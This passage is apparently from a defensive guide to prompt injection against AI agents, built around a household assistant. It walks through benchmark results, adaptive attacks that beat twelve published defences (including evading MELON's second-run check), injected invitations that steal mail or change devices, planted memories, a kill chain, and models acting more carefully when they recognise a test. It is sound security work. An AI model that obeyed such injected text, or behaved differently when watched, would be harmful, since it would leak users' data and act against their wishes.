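Users shouldn't have to write policies themselves. A rule that nobody outside the family may influence who receives an email would suit most homes, and the company that supplies the mail tool can write it once. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three general policies. Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that a fixed program stops most attacks without a policy, although it would not protect the recipient's address in Bob's case.

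### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A fixed program fails when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. For example, a shop's website may ask the agent to log in before it can pay, and then email it a code. Li and colleagues tested such situations with AgentDyn, a set of 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source.

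CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0 percent. DRIFT, a system that starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30 to 37 percent with those three models, and attacks succeeded between 0.8 and 3.1 percent of the time.

How much this matters depends on how often people request tasks in which outside text must decide what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a mail and calendar assistant should very rarely need this. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan along the way. Costa and colleagues, who used a broader definition, classified about 20 of the same tasks as depending on what the agent reads. The zero on AgentDyn is a fair result for open-ended errands, but it is weak evidence about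 a request like the one for the plumber. The AgentDyn researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removed one way for a user to approve a change of plan.

Stronger models should reduce this drawback, because they write programs that allow for more possibilities. A program can include one branch for a shop that requires a login and another for a shop that doesn't. But no program can cover "do whatever Anna's email asks". That request gives Anna the user's authority, and if an attacker controls Anna's account, the attacker gets it too. The user can limit the damage by being more specific, for instance by letting Anna's email change only the calendar.

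### Exceptions and tired users

Every rule that is too strict for some legitimate task produces another confirmation prompt for people to approve by habit. The stricter policy interrupted the message to the plumber, for example, even though it was a normal request. Willison raised the problem of habitual approval in 2023 as an objection to simple confirmation, and CaMeL's developers raise it about their own system.

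These designs do interrupt the user less than an assistant that asks about everything, because they need to ask only when the labels conflict with a policy. The interpreter can also give the exact reason for asking, such as that a recipient came from a stranger's email. This kind of information helped volunteers refuse unsafe requests. Nobody seems to have measured whether people still read such prompts after months of use.

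### What has reached products

Few, if any, makers of widely used assistants say that their product runs all of CaMeL or FIDES. Several products use parts of the approach, such as the action checks in Claude Code and Chrome, the address rule in Anthropic's web_fetch tool, and Google's central policy engine. In all of these products, though, the main model still reads outside text and then chooses its next action, which the stricter designs prevent.

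A developer can use different designs for different parts of a product. The household assistant could use fixed programs for sending mail, making payments and controlling the heating, where people usually know what they want before they ask. Open-ended errands on the web could go to a separate agent with no access to the family's mail or devices. If that agent finds a plumber online, it should hand over the name and number as labelled data. A person should check them before they go into the family's contacts, because the program that sends Anna's address uses the contacts without checking them.

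## Measuring how well a system resists

If a seller says an assistant blocks 98 percent of prompt injections, a buyer can't judge that figure without knowing who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they had and what counted as success. Anyone testing their own system has to settle the same points before starting.

### Setting up a test

1. State the attacker's goal as an event that software can detect. For the household assistant, one goal could be that text from the family's mail reaches an outside server, and another that the boiler's setting changes when nobody in the family asked for it.
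2. State what the attacker can write to, what they know about the defences and what they learn from each failure.
3. Set the number of attempts for each scenario. Count the successful attempts, and also the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.
4. Run ordinary tasks with the same settings, both with and without an attack.
5. Judge every run by what the system did, using the outbox, the server's log and the boiler's actual setting.

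The attacker's knowledge can completely change a test's result. The people who emailed Irarrázaval's assistant got no replies to learn from, whereas someone attacking a popular product can practise on their own account and watch every response. The tester should therefore know the defences in detail and be able to see how the system reacts.

The ordinary tasks show whether the assistant resists attacks only by failing to do its work. But a small change in the number completed may be due to chance. If an assistant completes 45 of 50 tasks before the owner adds a filter and 42 afterwards, the tester needs to run more tasks before concluding that the filter caused the drop.

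An assistant's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Rovo's history, for example, looked normal after a theft. A second model that grades the runs can also be wrong. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that such graders can be attacked, and its researchers checked their successful attacks by hand. Fixed checks also have gaps, since one that searches outgoing requests for a secret in plain text will miss the same secret encoded in Base64.

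The tester should attack the product as people will use it, which may involve more than one model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the product can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic included this fallback in its prompt injection tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that every successful attack in those tests ran on the fallback model. An attacker who could trigger the fallback on purpose would therefore face the weaker model. The tester should record which model answered in each run.

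Test content should also look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in normal use. OpenAI mentions this among the limits of its alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra. An inbox containing three messages from "Test User", for example, makes a test easy to recognise.

### How AgentDojo works

Many studies of prompt injection in agents use AgentDojo, a ready-made package that implements much of this procedure. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the package works and reports that it had more than 900 cases by then.

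AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace, and an office with mail, calendar and files. When the agent uses a tool to make a payment or send a message, the change persists in the simulation. Each security case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread mail for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The tester inserts the attack into otherwise realistic files and messages, at placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write.

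When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated world to see whether the user's task was completed and, separately, whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The package can also give the agent the attacker's goal directly, as a request from the user. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that it can resist attacks.

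The attacks that come with AgentDojo are now outdated. Its creators called them "relatively simple" in 2024 and suggested adding stronger ones, as well as tasks with images. GPT-5.5 has since resisted every attack in a run of 949 cases. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, states that Claude models now get near-perfect scores on most public tests of prompt injection. OpenAI reports the same for its latest models on commonly used tests. When every model scores near the top, a test can't show which is safer or whether a new defence helped.

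*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a model that checks tool calls before they run, uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks depend more on helpful outside instructions than AgentDojo's do, so a developer who tests a filter only on AgentDojo may not notice that it blocks helpful instructions, such as a shop's request to log in.

AgentDojo's simulated worlds are still useful if the tester uses new attacks. The attacks that came with AgentDojo hijacked Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, in 2 percent of cases, while attacks written to defeat the model hijacked it in 96 percent.

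### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

That second figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They chose 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

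The researchers attacked each defence with whichever method they thought most likely to work. One method used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks found so far. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. A third used the target model's parameters to calculate changes to the text. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Nine of the defences target prompt injection, and the other three are designed at least partly to stop jailbreaks.

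 RPO and Circuit Breakers deal mainly with jailbreaks, and Prompt Guard with both.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by an automated search | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
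| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the correct answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
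| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching looked excellent against AgentDojo's own attacks, which succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it detected almost all attacks, including some adapted to evade it.

Attacks on MELON show how knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and if the agent makes the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. The automated search found some attacks that happened to work only in the first run. Once the researchers gave it a description of MELON, it soon produced attacks designed to stay inactive in the second.

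People did better than software on a selection of scenarios. Between them, the competition's participants succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and fixed attacks in none. A company that can afford only an automated test should therefore also give a few people time to attack the system by hand, with a full description of its defences.

These rates don't predict how often attacks on ordinary users would succeed. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. This follows a long-standing convention in security of assuming that the attacker knows the design. But a defence that makes attacks take more time and resources may still prevent many of them, and the researchers consider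 detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because each test followed the set-up of the original paper.

All 12 defences try to influence the model or detect an attack. None fixes the agent's actions in advance as CaMeL does, so the study provides no evidence against such designs. It is, however, a reason to check how hard the attacker tried when a paper reports an attack success rate near zero. PIPETTE's good results, for instance, came against a small attacking model.

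### What the laboratories report

Anthropic now uses a newer test from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI models. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Competitors looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. An attack succeeded if it caused serious harm, such as stolen data or an unwanted payment. The test contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

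Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single attempts, and 2.0 percent of the time when they had 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5 percent for the older Opus 4.8, 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude in that respect. However, the attacks date from early 2026, before Opus 5 came out, and nobody rewrote them for it.

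Anthropic's other tests are meant to represent attackers who adapt. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before acting. The "detectors" inspect tool results, and auto mode adds a check on the agent's actions.

| Task | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
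| Coding | Detectors | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a computer's screen | Detectors | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Using a browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The browser result is the most impressive, in large part because of the safeguards. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and code in each environment checked whether they had worked. A buyer would also need to know how many ordinary tasks auto mode interrupted in the same environments, which Anthropic did not publish.

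A good score on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts in coding and 29.7 percent in the browser. More capable models also aren't always more resistant. In the browser, only 0.93 percent of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5.

Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and they risk detection each time they try. This argument is convincing for a company's private agent, but less so for a browser extension that anyone can install and study.

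OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from a 3 August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks, which matter more for data theft, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the low figure for direct attacks partly reflects training against the same attack model.

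### FrontierBreach, and why the tests disagree

PromptArmor, the security company that found many of the product attacks described earlier, published its own comparison, *FrontierBreach*, in November 2026. It places attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks are based on ones its researchers found in real products, and they try to steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes to systems. Every model ran at medium effort, with five attempts. These are some of the results.

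| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 10.1% to 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
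| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

The confidence intervals, which show how much the rates could vary by chance, are too wide to rank the two Gemini models or to separate GPT-6 Astra from Fable 5.2. The gap between each of these four models and Grok 4.5 is too large to be due to chance. The rate fell from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Because versions can differ this much, an owner should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

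PromptArmor sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if models look vulnerable, while the laboratories benefit if their own models look safe. An advantage of its test is that it gives competing models the same tasks. But its attacks are based on flaws in real products, and they may work best against the models those products used, including several Claude models.

Against Opus 5, attackers succeed 10.0 percent of the time on FrontierBreach with five attempts, 2.0 percent of the time on Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, and never in Anthropic's browser test with auto mode. All three results can be correct because the tests differ. FrontierBreach uses different attacks and longer tasks, in which the model reads more and has more reasons to run code or move files. It also ran the models at medium effort, while Anthropic used extended thinking on Gray Swan's test. The browser result is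 for a product that adds two layers of protection to the model.

Even closely related models can rank differently from one test to another. In OpenAI's indirect tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant of three versions, with an attack success rate of 2.94 percent, and Sol was the least, at 3.77 percent. On Gray Swan's test, Sol was the most resistant and Luna the least, with an attack success rate of 43.9 percent after 15 attempts. A buyer should therefore give most weight to the test that most resembles the planned use, and then test the finished system. The family should test its own assistant because none of these tests includes one that reads mail and invitations and controls a boiler.

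### What zero successes can prove

No attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, but the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose attacks would succeed in a share p of all similar scenarios. The chance of finding none in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

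p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember.

The limit of 2.3 percent is based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts in each scenario involve the same page, task and goal. If the model resists the first, it is more likely to resist the rest. Treating all the attempts as independent would wrongly lower the limit to about 0.23 percent. The 2.3 percent limit itself applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test, not to new techniques.

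By the same calculation, a tester needs 299 independent scenarios without a single successful attack to show with 95 percent confidence that attacks succeed in less than 1 percent of scenarios. Showing that they succeed in less than 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A family or small company can't run that many tests, so no practical number of tests would justify letting the assistant unlock the front door.

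### What happens after many attempts

A rate for 15 attempts also has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a rate for one or 1,000. If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another, Gray Swan's 2.0 percent for Opus 5 implies

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/15) ≈ 0.13% per attempt,

and therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0013)^1,000 ≈ 74%

over 1,000 attempts, using the unrounded rate. This turns a reassuring result into an alarming one, but it depends entirely on the assumption that attempts are independent.

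To check that assumption, the table compares published results with what independence would predict from the single-attempt rate. The results come from the newer Gray Swan test, an older Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer through its screen, reported by VentureBeat.

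| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer's screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

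The prediction is too high every time, and the error tends to grow with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of success against Opus 4.6 would reach 99 percent after only 24 attempts. The observed rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's later test of the same kind had 14 scenarios, so three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts in this one. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 95 percent.

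The reason is that scenarios differ. If scenario i has its own success rate p_i, and there are m scenarios, the share that an attacker breaks within n attempts is

(1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ].

This is never higher than the prediction from the average rate, and it is lower whenever the rates differ, because repeated attempts soon succeed in the weak scenarios but rarely in the strong ones.

Opus 5's results on a computer's screen without safeguards are an extreme case, because all the successful attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded overall, or 0.54 percent. The rate was about 7.5 percent in that one scenario and zero in the other 13. If every scenario had shared the overall rate, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one successful attempt within 200.

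The 74 percent is therefore probably too high as an average over many kinds of system. But an owner has one system, which may resemble the weak scenario, where each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success. An attacker would then have a 54 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts, which the owner could not have foreseen from the average of 0.54 percent per attempt.

An attacker's learning has the opposite effect. The formulas assume that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker. Results measured at one, ten and 100 attempts are more useful than estimates calculated from any one of them, provided the attacker could change tactics between attempts.

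The family's test should therefore list results separately for mail, invitations, web pages and stored memories. If 40 attempts through email fail and three of ten through invitations succeed, the success rate for invitations is 30 percent, but the combined rate is only 6 percent, which sounds tolerable. Because invitations succeed so often, the assistant shouldn't control the boiler in any conversation where it has read the calendar.

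## Detecting and handling attacks on live systems

An attack that no test included may still work on the family's assistant, so the owner needs a way to detect attacks and a plan for responding in the first few hours. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how common real attacks are. Most of the attacks on products described so far were researchers' demonstrations, and vendors often reported no sign of criminal use. Three companies have searched the web for hostile instructions that other people had already placed there.

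### What searches of the web have found

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages with well-known attack phrases, Gemini classified each phrase as part of the page's normal content or not, and people checked what remained. Most of the first hits were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

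The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and requests that AI agents stay away. One page sent agents to another page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the user's files. The malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the group would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but three months is a short basis for a forecast. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

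Google found little skill in these attempts. Hardly anyone had copied the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025, and most of the people who made the attempts seemed to be experimenting or joking. However, the archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email or calendar invitations, which matter more for a mail assistant.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases. Among all the attempts the company detected, the most common aim was to make an agent produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past automated content checks (9.5 percent). More than a third of the instructions were in plain view. In one case that was clearly part of a fraud, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained hidden instructions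 for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real ad checker.

The security company Forcepoint published ten more examples in April, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include instructions to delete backups, reveal a secret key and send $5,000 through PayPal. The PayPal site also appears in Unit 42's report. Some of the ten look less criminal than Sewani suggests. The page that asked for a key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", which is the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, and another page asked for a poem about corn. Sewani thinks that shared wording on several sites points to organised tools, but it could also come from people copying jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint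 findings, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

None of the three reports names a victim. They count attempts, because someone who finds a hostile page usually can't tell which assistants have read it or what they did next. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint also sell products that block such pages.

Even a documented loss can be hard to classify. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to do this, so the money was a prize. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the case as the first real financial impact of such an attack.

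### Why OWASP's vote and its incident count disagree

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the list OWASP (2026) published in early August. Coker reports that it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to defend against prompt injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

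According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP took the records for its incident count from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 of the records had enough detail to classify. Vulnerability databases list reported flaws whether or not a criminal ever used them, so the count doesn't measure how often criminals attack.

Strong defences probably explain part of the low count, since the best current models resist most crude attacks. But researchers keep finding attacks that work on large companies' products. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, any effect that defences have had on the count must come mainly from safeguards outside the model. Defences also can't explain why the hostile pages that Google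 found were so crude, because a page stays in the archive whether or not its attack works.

Google's explanation is that criminals weigh effort against reward. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and hijacked systems often failed to carry out the harmful action, so an ordinary phishing email was an easier way to steal a password. Google expects this to change because agents can now do more and criminals are using AI to automate their work.

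Incidents may also go unrecorded when victims notice nothing, like Rovo's users, or can't tell what caused the damage. Others may be recorded under a different heading. For example, if OWASP's classifiers sorted incidents by result, an attack like EchoLeak could count as disclosure of sensitive information. That category came second on the list and ranked about equally high in the vote and the data.

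All of these explanations could be partly right, but easier methods and poor records fit the evidence better than strong defences alone, because they account for both the crude web pages and the lack of named victims. Settling the question would require companies to publish how many skilled attempts they had blocked. Until they do, an owner shouldn't take first place on the list as a sign that attacks are frequent, or the low count as a sign that a particular assistant is safe.

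### Where monitoring can break an attack

Security teams call the series of stages in an attack a "kill chain". Defenders don't have to stop the first stage if they can stop a later one. Brodt and colleagues apply this idea to "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malicious software. The table lists their seven stages, with signs and countermeasures chosen for the household assistant.

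| Stage | What the attacker's text does | What to watch for | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Enters the context, for example in an invitation | Outside text in a session that can also control devices | Separate sessions for reading and for devices |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to break its rules (jailbreaking) | A refused action that succeeds after new wording | Checks in ordinary code |
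| Reconnaissance | Makes the model look for useful tools and files | Broad searches that the task doesn't need | Only the tools for the current task |
| Persistence | Stays in the mailbox, calendar or memory | A new memory, routine or scheduled task that nobody requested | Confirmation before saving |
| Command and control | Makes the assistant fetch new orders | Repeated requests to one unfamiliar address | An allow-list of addresses |
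| Lateral movement | Spreads to other apps, agents or people | Outgoing mail that repeats incoming text | Approval before sending |
| Action on objective | Steals data, spends money or operates a device | A new recipient, or a device command that nobody gave | Limits in the device or account |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a shorter essay by the same researchers, traces the calendar attack that streamed video of a Gemini user. The attack needed no reconnaissance, because the attackers already knew the product, and no command and control, because the invitation contained the whole plan. Monitoring for either stage would have missed it. Privilege escalation is often unnecessary too. A mail assistant is allowed to forward emails, so a jailbreak detector would miss an attack that makes it forward one.

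Command and control by prompts alone is still rare. Brodt and colleagues found it in two of 36 cases. In one, from October 2024, planted memories made ChatGPT return repeatedly to a page on GitHub where the attacker could post new instructions. This kind of control requires persistence, so deleting the planted memory ends it.

The researchers counted four or more stages in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 since then. The trend should not alarm an owner much, because the researchers selected the cases and most were demonstrations. They also counted a hostile email as persistent if it simply stayed in the inbox.

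Every successful attack passes through the first stage and the last. An alarm at the last stage is more reliable because hostile text is often hard to recognise when it arrives, but that alarm comes later. An alert about a strange email can still help protect the rest of the mailbox, while a burglar may already be inside by the time someone sees an alert about an unlocked door. Monitoring therefore can't replace limits on irreversible actions.

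A canary token is a simple alarm for data theft. The owner puts a unique, invented value among the real data and watches for it to turn up elsewhere. The family could leave a fake letter in the mailbox with a web address that nobody has a reason to open. If the server records a visit, something has read the letter and followed the link. This works even if the attacker encoded the letter on its way out. But the token reveals a theft only after it has happened, and an attacker who takes other letters won't trigger it. The family must also make sure the mail program's link checker doesn't open the address.

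Software can check for worms by comparing outgoing messages with incoming ones, since a worm has to copy its own instructions to spread. Normal replies and forwards also repeat incoming text, so a sudden run of similar messages is better evidence of a worm than a single match.

### What to log

When an alarm goes off, an investigator has to find out which text caused the action. For a product, this requires a record of:

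- the full context of each model call, with the source of every part;
- every tool call, with its exact values and its result;
- every confirmation prompt, word for word, and the user's answer;
- every change to memory, routines and scheduled tasks, with the session that led to it;
- the version of the model and the fingerprint of each tool description;
- outgoing requests, as recorded by the network rather than by the agent.

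The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. They will contain private letters, so the owner should limit who can read them and should delete them after a fixed period. But the record of where a memory came from has to last as long as the memory does, because planted memories still worked after 100 harmless sessions in the *Trojan Hippo Bench* tests.

Alerts should be based on what the agent does rather than on suspicious phrases, which also appear in harmless text such as newsletters about prompt injection. A first message to an unknown recipient, a scheduled task that nobody requested, and a device command soon after the agent has read a stranger's text are rarer than such phrases and more informative.

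Investigators also need to be careful when using AI to read the logs, because the logs contain the attacker's text. Unit 42 put a notice at the top of its report telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it. A model that fails to separate data from instructions might also fail to follow that notice, so a model that reads logs should have no tools and no web access.

### Stopping the attack and cleaning up

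The order of the response matters, because some steps destroy evidence and others fail if the attacker's text is still in place.

1. Make any dangerous device safe by hand.
2. Pause every session and scheduled task, and disconnect the agent from its tools. Closing the chat isn't enough, since a scheduled task can run without it.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials in each connected service. Changing the account's password may not do this, because many services give the agent a separate key.
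4. Copy the logs, the memory and any suspicious messages before deleting anything.
5. Replace passwords, keys and codes that the agent could have read, and cancel any download links it created.
6. Trace the action back to the text that caused it. Look for copies in other mailboxes, shared documents and search indexes.
7. Remove that text, then delete the memories, routines and tasks that date from after it arrived. In the opposite order, the agent might read the text again and save it again.
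8. Tell the people whose data may have leaked and anyone who received a message from the agent. Send the provider a copy of the hostile text.
9. Repeat the attack on an isolated copy of the system. Reconnect the agent only when the attack fails, and with fewer permissions than before.

A company can do some of these steps at the same time. If personal data has leaked, EU privacy law may also require the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

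Suppose the family hasn't yet restricted the boiler, and wakes one Friday to a cold house. The boiler's log shows that the assistant switched the heating off at 21:14 the night before, although nobody had asked it to.

One parent turns the heating on at the boiler. The other signs in to the home, mail and calendar accounts in a browser and removes the assistant's access to each. They don't ask the assistant to disconnect itself, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions. Then they pause its scheduled tasks and save copies of its history, memories and task list.

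The conversation history shows a question about the weekend at 21:12, an ordinary answer, and a "thanks" just before the heating went off. The calendar contains an invitation with a very long title, which arrived on Monday from an unknown address. The task list includes a task nobody created that summarises new messages every evening.

The family now has a bigger problem than the boiler, because the assistant may have been passing on their mail since Monday. An empty Sent folder doesn't rule this out, since the assistant could have sent the data inside a web address. Only the provider has the network records that would show this, so the family has to assume that a stranger has every message from that week. They change the mail password and the alarm code, which was in a letter from the security company, and they warn a relative who had emailed bank details.

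They delete the invitation, the task and all memories saved since Monday. If the assistant doesn't show dates, they delete every memory and re-enter their preferences. After reporting the invitation to the provider, they reconnect the lights. They then reconnect the heating, but only with a fixed temperature range and only in sessions that can't read the calendar.

### Reporting a flaw, and why it may get no number

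Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. A useful report contains the exact hostile text, the product's version and settings, and how many attempts were made and how many worked. Researchers should run these tests on their own accounts, as in the calendar study. The vendor may still reject the report, as happened with Shaikh and Montaruli's reports on poisoned tool descriptions, or stop replying, as Atlassian did over Rovo.

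Many security flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared public catalogue. The catalogue developed around software that customers install. Customers can use the number to look up which versions are affected and whether they need an update. For example, CVE-2025-53773 identifies a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let injected instructions run code on a programmer's computer.

Assistants often run on the provider's servers, where the provider can fix a flaw for everybody at once. Customers have nothing to install, so the provider may see no need for a CVE number. It can still choose to have one assigned, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. Large vendors also commonly assign CVE numbers for their own products, so a vendor is unlikely to issue one if it decides that a report describes expected behaviour, as Microsoft did with tool descriptions from a hostile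 server. A model's general tendency to follow injected instructions doesn't fit the CVE system well, because no single version introduced it and no update removes it.

A buyer who finds nothing under a product's name in the catalogue has therefore learned very little. The vendor's own security notices and researchers' posts are better places to look.

### What the EU now requires of manufacturers

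Until recently, companies mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software, to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. They must report vulnerabilities in their products that a malicious actor is currently exploiting, and incidents that severely affect the products' security.

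ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
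| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

If a manufacturer learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November that criminals were exploiting a flaw in its smart speaker, it would have to send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it had a fix ready on 20 November, the final report would be due by 4 December.

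The manufacturer reports once, through an online platform that was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform sends the report to ENISA and to the national response teams in the countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the authorities can delay sharing it more widely. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users.

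Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, so a boiler controller sold in 2022 is included. Organisations that maintain open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop such products. Most of the Act's other obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

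These rules would not have covered most attacks that researchers have demonstrated. A researcher who opens a window in a test isn't a malicious actor, so the manufacturer has no exploited vulnerability to report unless a criminal uses the same method. The reporting period also starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, so a company that keeps poor logs has less to report.

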